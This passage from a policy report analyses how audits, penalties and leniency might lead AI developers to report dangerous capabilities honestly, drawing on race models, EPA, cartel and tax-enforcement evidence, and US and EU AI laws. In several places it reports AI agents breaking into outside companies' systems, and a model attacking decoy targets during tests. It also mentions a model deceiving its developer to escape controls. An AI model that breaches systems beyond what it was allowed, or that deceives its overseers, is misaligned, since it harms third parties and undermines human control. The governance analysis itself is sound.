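Some experimental evidence supports the view that falling behind matters more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not explain their choices. Unsafe development came from competition, early habits and responses to rivals, and it could persist even when participants faced substantial risk themselves. But the experiment did not test honesty, and company boards may not behave like participants in a simplified race.

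A developer also cannot tell whether a rival is hiding a result or has nothing to report. A rival whose model is below the threshold will launch on time without lying, and its launch can raise K as much as a dishonest rival's. The honest rival's model is probably weaker, though, so it should win fewer customers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have begun to account for rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that adjusting did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

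Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, another justification is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from honestly declaring that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

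In the two-developer example, a clause like OpenAI's would lower K when the rival goes ahead without safeguards. If the clause cut K from 140 to 90, reporting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even at a pq of 0.2. The public would get a warning and weaker safeguards, but it would get neither if both developers hid their results. A strict promise would protect the public better than a conditional one if developers kept it.

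The clause would not help much if the rival hid its result, because OpenAI could then hardly confirm that the rival's system was high-risk. The clause also gives a developer a reason to believe the worst about its competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Audits of its rivals could provide that confidence, so they might make Anthropic more careful as well as making the rivals more honest.

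### What information does to a race

Rivals also learn from reports how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models how such knowledge affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. The larger μ is, the less a team can gain by choosing a lower s.

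Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. When they know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when μ is large (above about 1.67 when e is 0.5).

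In this model, the outcome is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. That is a poor reason to skip capability tests, because the model assumes that a team can make its system safe without knowing what the system can do.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The state that performs better is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead raises its chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 percent chance when m is 10.

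Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge because it shows weak states that they are far behind, which gives them less reason to gamble. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, public knowledge is more dangerous, because two states that know they are close will both cut corners. When μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at m = 6.

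In that case, the ranking matters less than it may seem. At the extreme where the better score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with either kind of knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true capabilities. The Sputnik launch, by contrast, was a real demonstration by a close rival, and it made the United States hurry its own satellite programme. These cases show that revealing capabilities could either slow a race or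 speed it up, but nobody can measure decisiveness well enough to predict which effect will be stronger.

Neither model includes audits, penalties or a choice about what to reveal. Both also assume that a disaster harms everyone equally, whereas an AI company may bear little of the harm its AI systems cause to others.

### Reporting in confidence or in public

If developers report confidentially to a regulator, each still knows only its own capability, as in the models' private case. Public reports bring them closer to the public case, but rivals learn only that an AI model has crossed a threshold, not by how much.

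Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one. Each frontier model largely builds on the last, which is an argument for confidentiality. But developers who know nothing about their rivals may wrongly believe they are far behind, as the US Air Force did. A regulator holding everyone's reports could correct such mistakes, for example by announcing that no developer had yet crossed a given threshold.

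Public reports can help both developers report honestly. Suppose one gets its result first and publishes it. The rival then has a K of 60 and reports too, so the first developer earns 280. If the first developer had published nothing and the rival had inferred that it was hiding its result, both would have hidden and earned 200. With confidential reports, each developer has to guess what the other did, unless the regulator tells it.

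Employees can also contradict a public report more easily than a confidential one, because they can read it. If publication added the 10 percent chance of a leak considered earlier, the chance of getting caught would be 0.28, just enough to make reporting the best choice whatever the rival does. But publication may also reveal secrets and bring bad press. If those costs were 15, a confidential report would cost 125 instead of 140 when the rival hid, and a pq of 0.25 would be enough.

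Companies mix public and confidential reporting. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with sensitive details removed and aims to have outsiders review them. A regulator could require a full confidential report at once and a short public statement later, perhaps when the model goes on sale. Rivals could then test the model, so they would learn little from the statement that they could not find out themselves. But outsiders could not challenge a false report about a model that the developer used only internally.

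### When a dangerous capability helps sales

A report that a model has crossed a threshold also advertises the model, especially when the threshold concerns hacking, which draws on the programming skills that customers pay for. If safeguards and delay cost a developer 100 but the publicity brings in 70, K is 30, and a pq of 0.06 is enough to make it report. If the publicity brings in 120, K is −20 and the developer reports even if nobody audits it.

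A developer may also want to impress its rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists earlier explanations for why firms reveal research successes, including signaling strength and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. A close rival might speed up instead, as the United States did after Sputnik.

OpenAI's cyber declarations in 2026 show how warnings about danger can accompany product promotion. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would soon reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, alongside upcoming launches for Codex, its coding product, according to CISO Marketplace (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the higher "Critical" level. On 1 September, *Path to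 Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Two days later, *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT‑6 Astra as both the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level.

These reports came with burdens for OpenAI. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, delayed parts of its development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing costs. Some of this would have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These burdens make it unlikely that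 the declaration was only marketing. But they do not show that K was large, since OpenAI also gained from the publicity and could hardly have kept Astra's abilities secret once customers were using it.

These declarations also do not show that developers always report unflattering findings. A developer that reported only the crossings that helped sales would have made the same announcements about cybersecurity. Few customers want help with biological weapons, so a crossing there brings the burden without the publicity. Honesty about cyber abilities is therefore weak evidence of honesty about biological ones.

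Some of what OpenAI published was unflattering. It reported that its earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, tried to attack decoy targets in 56 percent of tests that simulated a hacking benchmark. But that figure appeared beside a zero for Astra, which made the new model look better. OpenAI designed the test in response to the Hugging Face incident, which may explain why it did not publish the figure earlier.

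Anthropic offers a better example, because what it disclosed had no obvious commercial value. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. That order fits the two-developer example, in which a developer loses less by being honest when its rival is honest. It would also fit if Anthropic checked its records because of the news, or expected the breaches to come out anyway because they had victims outside the company.

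Random audits of models that their developers call harmless would be better evidence, but a few would not be conclusive. If developers hid a crossing in one such model in ten, and an audit detected a hidden crossing with probability q = 0.4, ten audits would still find nothing about two times in three.

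## What happened when other regulators rewarded self-reporting?

For decades, governments have offered leniency to polluters and price-fixers who turn themselves in, and economists have measured some of the results. Other researchers have tested similar rules on students in laboratories, or studied how honest taxpayers are when the tax office can check their answers. These studies provide figures that the running example only assumes, such as how many people confess when confessing is slightly better for them than hiding.

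### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally divides a civil penalty into two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that takes back what the violator gained by breaking the rule. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation can avoid the whole gravity part.

The EPA sets nine conditions. The company must discover the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It usually has 60 days to correct the problem, and it must prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The EPA excludes repeat violations, as well as violations that caused serious harm, may have created an imminent and substantial danger, or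 broke an earlier order or settlement. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets a 75 percent reduction. The agency does not recommend prosecution for crimes that a qualifying company discloses.

The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. This matches the lower limit on D, the sanction for a late report, which has to cancel V, the gain from delay. In practice the agency rarely collects anything. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) has penalty data for 70 percent of the disclosures made from 2001 to 2005, and 97 percent of those ended with no penalty. The EPA may waive collection when the gain is insignificant, so many of these companies had probably saved very little.

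Two of the EPA's conditions for leniency would cause problems in a scheme for AI developers. If the law required a capability test, a developer that hid the result and later confessed would not qualify, because it had not found the result voluntarily. A developer might also be disqualified if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that could count as a substantial danger even if nobody had used the model that way. The EPA has sensible reasons for both exclusions, but a regulator that copied them could not offer leniency for the concealment that matters most.

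The policy is still in force. Its text dates from 2000, and the agency updated its guidance in 2021, according to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. Pritzlaff's 2025 memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, tells enforcement staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits. It also requires findings of violation to be clear and unambiguous, and requires staff to get approval from the head of their office before they propose outside audits in a settlement. Capability tests seldom give unambiguous results, so a similar requirement for clear findings would make a developer less likely to lose S even after an auditor has found something.

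EPA received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal year 2025, covering 957 facilities, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. It concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year, the most in nine years (EPA, 2026). But in *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, EDGI objects that the agency now relies almost entirely on administrative cases instead of taking polluters to court. That could weaken the threat that encourages self-reporting, since courts can impose more severe remedies.

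Few of the companies that could use the policy do so. In 2005, by Stafford's count, about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000 and regulated about 1.1 million. Many of the facilities that didn't disclose had nothing to report, but a federal inspection rate of about 2 percent a year is still a weak threat. If federal inspections were the only risk, the total loss from being caught would have to be about 50 times the cost of reporting to make a violator report. State inspections make getting caught more likely, in some programmes much more.

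Uncertainty about the reward may also discourage companies from reporting. They now report through an online system. Except for certain violations of the emergency-planning law, the system sends only an acknowledgement, according to National Law Review, and the EPA decides whether the company qualifies for leniency if and when it considers enforcement. A company with an unusual or serious violation therefore has to report it before knowing what D will be.

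### What companies chose to disclose

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found by its usual methods. They coded 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which contained about 3,400 violations. They compared these with EPA records from the same years, which included about 19,700 violations in administrative cases and a smaller number in civil court cases.

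| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Administrative cases | Civil court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share concerning reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.7% | Under 5% |
| Average fine per violation, before any leniency | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

A reporting violation can be serious. Firefighters, for example, need to know which chemicals are in a burning warehouse. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore measured severity by the fine the EPA proposed before any reduction, and disclosed violations were less serious by that measure too. The same was true within each law except the Clean Air Act, which had too few disclosed cases to support a conclusion.

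One telephone company, GTE, accounted for 511 of the 600 violations that an EPA newsletter highlighted in 1998. It had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. The part of its fine based on the seriousness of the violations came to $2.38 million, and the part based on its economic gain from them came to only $52,264.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that this split explains much of the pattern. Suppose a violation carries a fine F, of which a share x is for gravity. A company that discloses pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent pays pF on average, where p is the chance that the EPA finds the violation on its own. Disclosing is cheaper if p is greater than 1 − x. GTE's x was 0.98, so it gained from disclosing if it put its chance of being caught above 2 percent. For a leaking chimney, where half of the fine might recover money saved on equipment,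 the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

The formula leaves out the cost of correcting the violation, and including it strengthens the argument. Even if the fine is waived entirely, a company that discloses still has to pay for the correction. Suppose the chance of getting caught is 0.2, the gravity fine is 50 (in thousands of dollars) and the EPA waives all of it for companies that disclose. If the correction is sending in a missing form, which costs 1, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 51, or about 10, so the company discloses. If it needs a new filter that costs 100, the expected cost of silence is 0.2 × 150 = 30, so it keeps quiet. The gravity fine would have to reach 400 before disclosing cost no more than silence, which is the penalty in the running example with different units.

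A crossed capability threshold is more like the missing filter than the missing form, because reporting it obliges the developer to build safeguards and delay a launch. An honest report also warns others, as the notice about the batteries did. The record of the Audit Policy suggests that leniency alone would lead developers to report late paperwork and incomplete test logs, but few concealed crossings.

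Other explanations fit the same data. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. Companies that disclose illegal emissions may face private lawsuits, which the EPA's leniency does not cover. Some companies may disclose small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico could not tell these explanations apart with their data. They suggest that the EPA could test the last one by announcing, in a few places, that disclosures would not affect anyone's chance of an inspection.

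Their comparison is also limited because inspectors look for what they consider important, so the EPA's own cases are not a fair sample of all violations. The cases come from the policy's early years. Stafford notes that the number of disclosures later rose and the mix of laws shifted somewhat, but that the agency's database cannot be used to repeat the analysis. The pattern had probably not disappeared by 2018. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reported about 545 online disclosures a year, over half of them under the emergency-planning law. That law also accounted for 72 percent of the violations in Pfaff and Sanchirico's sample.

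### Who comes forward, and what happens next

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that a facility was more likely to disclose under the EPA's Audit Policy if the agency had recently inspected it, taken enforcement action against it or singled it out for a special programme. In these programmes the agency warns a group of companies in writing that they are more likely to be inspected if they do not audit themselves and disclose what they find. In one letter, the EPA told small steel mills that they had an opportunity to act before federal and state inspections increased.

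This supports the theory's claim that confession depends on p. It also means leniency did not replace inspections, because the agency had to spend money on enforcement to get the confessions. Some of the effect may come from inspectors choosing facilities that had more to confess.

In a separate study, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) examined what happened after facilities disclosed. Using records of Clean Air Act inspections from 1991 to 2003, they matched facilities that disclosed with others in the same industry that had not disclosed but had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two preceding years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed.

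Regulators inspected the disclosing facilities 21 percent less often afterwards than the matched ones. In the unmatched full sample, the difference was only 6 percent. Facilities with a clean recent record had the largest reduction, at 27 percent. Those with a recent violation had no detectable reduction, which suggests that inspectors interpreted a disclosure based on what they already thought of the company.

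Toffel and Short also estimate that later inspections of disclosing facilities were more than twice as likely to find no violations. This must refer to odds, not probabilities, because about 85 percent of all inspections in the data found none. Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 85 percent to about 92, so the share of inspections finding a violation would fall from 15 percent to about 8. That would be a substantial improvement, but Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may have become more lenient towards companies that had confessed, and inspection records can't be used to separate that leniency from a real drop in violations. The matching also cannot rule out that the disclosing facilities had just hired better managers, who would have reduced violations anyway.

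There is little research on the policy's overall effect. In an earlier study of hazardous waste rules, Stafford found no significant evidence that the federal policy changed compliance, though state laws on self-audits may have reduced violations.

Inspecting companies less often after they report a violation may be a useful reward, but it also lowers p for their next violation. Suppose an AI regulator audits developers at a rate of 0.5 and cuts that by 21 percent for any developer that has reported a crossing. The rate falls to 0.395, so hiding the next crossing costs $79 million on average, and the developer hides it to avoid a burden of $100 million. If the rate starts at 0.65, it falls to 0.51 and hiding costs $103 million, so the developer reports. If the rate starts at 0.65 but falls by 27 percent, the reduction that clean facilities received, hiding costs $95 million and the developer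 hides the crossing.

Stafford analyses this trade-off in a model where regulators inspect facilities with poor records more often. She separates inadvertent violations, such as a leaking tank that nobody noticed, from deliberate ones, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary dump. Rewarding disclosure with gentler enforcement increases auditing, repair and disclosure of inadvertent violations. But she finds that, under reasonable conditions, facilities can substitute disclosure for deliberate compliance, which can leave the environment worse off. For AI developers, crossing a threshold is usually inadvertent, while hiding it is deliberate. A developer could report an early crossing that everyone expected, then benefit from lighter audits when it had something worse to hide.

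Applying any of these figures to AI is a large extrapolation. Toffel and Short studied nearly 20,000 facilities, which were inspected about once a year on average by inspectors who could measure what came out of a chimney. A handful of AI developers would be too few to provide a similar comparison group, and a clean audit of an AI model is much weaker evidence of compliance than a clean emissions test.

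### Self-reporting in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who chooses to follow them. Murphy and Stranlund (2005) recruited 180 students at the University of Massachusetts for *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*. Each student chose how much to earn from production, knowing that a higher income meant a higher chance of an accident. The accident itself cost the student nothing. Students had a 60 percent chance of being audited. An audit always found any accident and led to a $2.50 fine, so staying silent about an accident cost $1.50 on average.

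In six of the seven treatments, students could agree to report any accident in return for a smaller, certain fine. The fine varied, and in three treatments a student had to pay 20 cents to learn whether an accident had happened. Each student played all seven treatments, in one of six orders. The table covers the five treatments with the most informative results. The numbers of accidents and audits are Murphy and Stranlund's estimates for all 180 students, and the shares are calculated from them.

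| Treatment | Fine for reporting | Accidents | Share of accidents reported | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance to report | – | 92 | – | 108 |
| Free knowledge, high fine | $2.35 | 83 | 22% | 96 |
| Free knowledge, middle fine | $1.50 | 91 | 47% | 82 |
| Free knowledge, low fine | $0.97 | 112 | 72% | 61 |
| Knowledge costs 20 cents | $0.97 | 99 | About 60% | 73 |

In the middle treatment, reporting cost the same as staying silent, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend. The number of accidents was almost the same as without self-reporting, and the regulator needed 24 percent fewer audits. This is good evidence for their claim that self-reporting can save audits without weakening deterrence.

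The results don't support the assumption that people switch to honesty as soon as it becomes slightly cheaper. A risk-neutral student would never report an accident when the fine for reporting was $2.35 and would always report when it was $0.97. The students reported 22 percent of accidents at the higher fine and 72 percent at the lower one. If the expected loss from hiding is 100, as in the running example, the lower fine corresponds to a reporting burden of about 65. If developers behaved like the students, a regulator would need a large margin above the truthful-reporting condition and would still miss more than a quarter of crossings.

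Companies with lawyers and financial analysts may respond to incentives more predictably than students playing for a few dollars. But the students had to decide whether to report before learning whether an accident had occurred, whereas a developer decides after seeing an awkward result and with a launch date approaching, when the temptation to hide it is probably greatest.

The last row adds deliberate ignorance. The fine for reporting is still $0.97, as in the row above, but a student who did not pay the 20 cents had nothing to report. The share of accidents reported fell from 72 to about 60 percent. The drop is modest, but the cost is also small, at less than a tenth of the full fine.

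Lower fines for self-reported accidents also made students less careful. As the fine fell from $2.35 to $0.97, accidents rose from 83 to 112. This result does not carry over directly because, unlike an accident, crossing a threshold is not necessarily something a regulator wants to prevent. But a regulator that reduced K by accepting weaker safeguards would face a similar trade-off, since it would get more reports but less protection from each.

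The total number of fines rose too, from 55 without self-reporting to 72 in the middle treatment, because every reported accident led to a fine. Only 29 of those 72 were for accidents that an audit uncovered. This fits Arun Malik's prediction that self-reporting leads to more penalties overall but fewer that the authority has to prove. The students could not dispute a fine or make audits less effective, and audits never missed anything, so the experiment provides no evidence about q.

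### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, for example to fix prices. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has given automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins, provided that it cooperates. Its cooperating employees also receive immunity. Before 1993, prosecutors had more discretion, so a company could not be sure that confessing would bring immunity.

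It is hard to tell whether the programme deterred any cartels, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) instead uses the number of cartels that prosecutors discovered over about twenty years, which depends on both how many cartels exist and how easily prosecutors find them.

A simplified example with invented starting numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose there are 1,000 industries. Each year 5 percent of the competitive ones form a cartel, and prosecutors discover and break up 20 percent of the cartels. The number of cartels settles at 200, with 40 discovered each year. Now suppose leniency makes detection 62 percent more likely, cuts the rate at which cartels form by 59 percent, or does both. Those two percentages are Miller's estimates.

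| Effect of leniency | Discoveries per year before | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection only | 40 | 65 | 43 | 134 |
| Fewer new cartels only | 40 | 40 | 19 | 93 |
| Both | 40 | 65 | 19 | 60 |

Miller found that discoveries rose around the time the programme began and then fell below their earlier level. Under his model, the rise points to better detection and the later fall points to deterrence. Without the model, the fall could have been mistaken for a sign that the programme was failing.

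Discoveries would also fall if cartels became better at hiding a few years after 1993, even if there were as many cartels as before. Much larger fines in the 1990s could have deterred cartels too, and the United States introduced the leniency programme everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. Miller's estimates are strong evidence that something reduced the number of detectable cartels, and somewhat weaker evidence that leniency alone did so.

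In the running example's terms, leniency for cartels works mainly by raising the chance of getting caught, because every member knows enough to expose the others. Suppose a member would lose 500 if caught, and prosecutors would find the cartel unaided with probability 0.2. A member who stays silent loses 100 on average if the others also stay silent. That average loss rises to 140 if there is a 10 percent chance that another member confesses first, and to 300 if the chance is 50 percent. Each member knows that the others are making the same calculation, so suspicion alone can start a race to confess.

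A lone developer has no partner that could report it first. Its rivals do not know its test results, and a rival that reports crossing a threshold does not expose anyone else. The developer also has to pay for safeguards and accept delay however early it confesses, whereas a cartel member mainly gives up illegal profits and pays damages to customers. Perhaps the closest parallel to a cartel partner is an outside evaluator that helped the developer hide a result, since both would then face a penalty. A regulator could offer immunity to whichever came forward first, which would make collusion riskier but would not affect a developer that tested its model alone.

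Other corporate crimes are a better match, because the company usually confesses to its own conduct. In March 2026 the Justice Department issued its first department-wide policy on self-disclosure of corporate crimes other than antitrust violations. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Department Of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026), the policy sets out when prosecutors will decline to charge a company that discloses, and offers penalty reductions of 50 to 75 percent for disclosures that narrowly miss the requirements. Disclosing only to a regulator generally does not qualify. An AI developer that confessed to a safety agency could therefore still face prosecution if it had broken criminal law, and it would count that risk in D. The policy is too recent to have produced evidence of its effects.

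Miller's method would not help much in checking whether AI leniency worked. In a field with 2 discoveries a year instead of 40, the expected pattern would be about 3 discoveries in the first year and then 1 a year, too few to distinguish from chance.

### Income that somebody else also reports

The Danish tax authority gives little leniency, but an experiment done with its cooperation provides some of the best evidence on how detection affects honesty. Kleven and colleagues followed more than 40,000 taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it randomly chose people from both groups and sent them letters threatening an audit.

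Danish employers, banks and other institutions report most of what people earn directly to the tax authority, so it can see when a taxpayer leaves that income out. For other income, such as earnings from self-employment, the authority relies on what the taxpayer declares unless it carries out an audit. The audits found that people had failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that somebody else reported and roughly 40 percent of the income that nobody else reported. Total evasion was low because somebody else reported around 95 percent of all income. Audits cannot trace all undeclared cash, so the 40 percent figure may be too low.

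The contrast suggests that the taxpayers were honest mostly where lying would not work. Self-employed people may also differ from employees in other ways, since neither group was randomly assigned, but the audits and letters were. Both raised the income that people declared themselves, and neither changed the income that others had reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

Third-party reporting makes p × q nearly 1 at very little cost, because a computer can compare two numbers for every taxpayer. In the running example, raising the chance of getting caught to 0.95 would reduce the smallest penalty needed for concealment from 400 to about 5. No increase in fines or leniency discussed so far has nearly as large an effect.

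It is hard to find someone who could play the employer's part. A cloud company knows how much computing power a developer used, but not what the model can do. Large customers have power over a supplier and can check some abilities after a release. Toffel and Short describe a scheme in which US regulators encouraged clothing brands to monitor the Los Angeles factories that sewed for them. In 1998 the brands and the monitors they hired carried out over 10,000 audits, ten times the number of government inspections. The monitoring was erratic, but a later evaluation found that monitored factories committed fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations. However, business customers would have less reason to look for AI abilities that harm only outsiders, and none could examine a model before its release.

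An outside evaluator that runs its own tests and sends the results straight to the regulator is closer to the Danish system, provided the developer does not choose and pay the evaluator. But even an independent evaluator has no record of abilities to look up, as a bank has of interest payments, and its tests may miss the same things as the developer's.

Outside results for only some capabilities would still help a regulator decide what to audit. In Denmark, tax audits changed behaviour only for income that no third party had reported. Similarly, an AI regulator with outside results for hacking but none for biological weapons would get more from auditing biological weapons capabilities next.

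## Do current AI laws and agreements make honest reporting pay?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers of frontier AI to report on the risks of their models. The American laws rely mostly on developers to assess themselves, and they cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer a share of its worldwide turnover, which for a large company may be hundreds of times more. None of these laws seems to offer a fixed reduction in the fine to a developer that hid a result and later reports it.

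### What each regime requires

| Regime | What developers must report | Who checks | Largest penalty | Leniency for disclosure | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Risk assessments at release and, for internal use, about every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | No required audit | $1 million per violation | None | Yes, for safety staff |
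| California SB 813 (from 2027) | Nothing | Verifiers that developers may choose to hire | None for developers | An audit counts as evidence in lawsuits | None |
| California AB 1405 (registry by 2029) | Nothing; auditors must register | A state agency, which checks the auditors | Removal of the auditor from the registry | – | Yes, for auditors' staff |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | A new state office; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million | None | None in the Act |
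| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Internal-use risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | None in published summaries | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents; signatories also report on each model | The EU's AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signing the code can reduce a fine | Yes, under a general EU directive |
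| White House accord (September 2026) | No legal duty | An external auditor | None | – | – |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that defines their capability thresholds and, when they release a model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

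These summaries are the closest thing in the California law to a capability report, but crossing a threshold does not start a deadline. The 15-day limit applies only to critical safety incidents. Most of these involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, though the list also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer that uses a new model only internally can therefore wait until its next summary to disclose that the model has crossed a threshold. If each day of waiting is worth $0.5 million, as in the earlier example of late reports, three months of lawful delay are worth about $45 million.

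Developers also set their own thresholds. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with an unfavorable result could therefore raise the threshold and justify the change up to 30 days later. Having to publish the change is some restraint, but outsiders would not know what result had prompted it.

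SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects honest developers from wrongful penalties, but it also helps dishonest ones. If the attorney general could overcome this defence in only half of cases where a hidden result came to light, the chance of a penalty would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The reasonableness requirement may still help against weak tests. A developer that let its model attempt a network attack five times might sincerely believe the model harmless, and a court could still find that belief unreasonable.

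Since nobody has to audit the summaries, detection in California depends largely on employees. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. If an employee who sues shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules reduce the risk of speaking up, but they do not reward it. Even if a law gave an informant all of a $1 million fine, the award would only match the lost earnings assumed earlier for an engineer who comes forward.

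New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, with three differences that matter for honest reporting. First, the state must agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal summaries, so a developer cannot set its own. Second, the 72 hours for reporting an incident begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot delay by postponing a formal finding. Third, large developers must share the cost of the office that administers the law. This gives the office its own funding and so less reason to save money by doing less, although the law does not require it to carry out any audits.

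Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first, with no counterpart in California or New York. Developers will have to publish redacted audit reports (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The law also creates confidential reporting channels for employees (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026) and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

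An annual audit of every large developer raises the audit probability, p, to 1, but it may do little for detection power, q. The Illinois audit checks compliance with the law. An auditor who reads test records may find that they contradict a published summary, but has no evident duty to test the model and would learn little about a capability the developer never looked for. The developer also hires the auditor. If q were only 0.1 for such an audit, auditing every report would be no better than auditing one in four at a q of 0.4.

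### Two California laws about auditors

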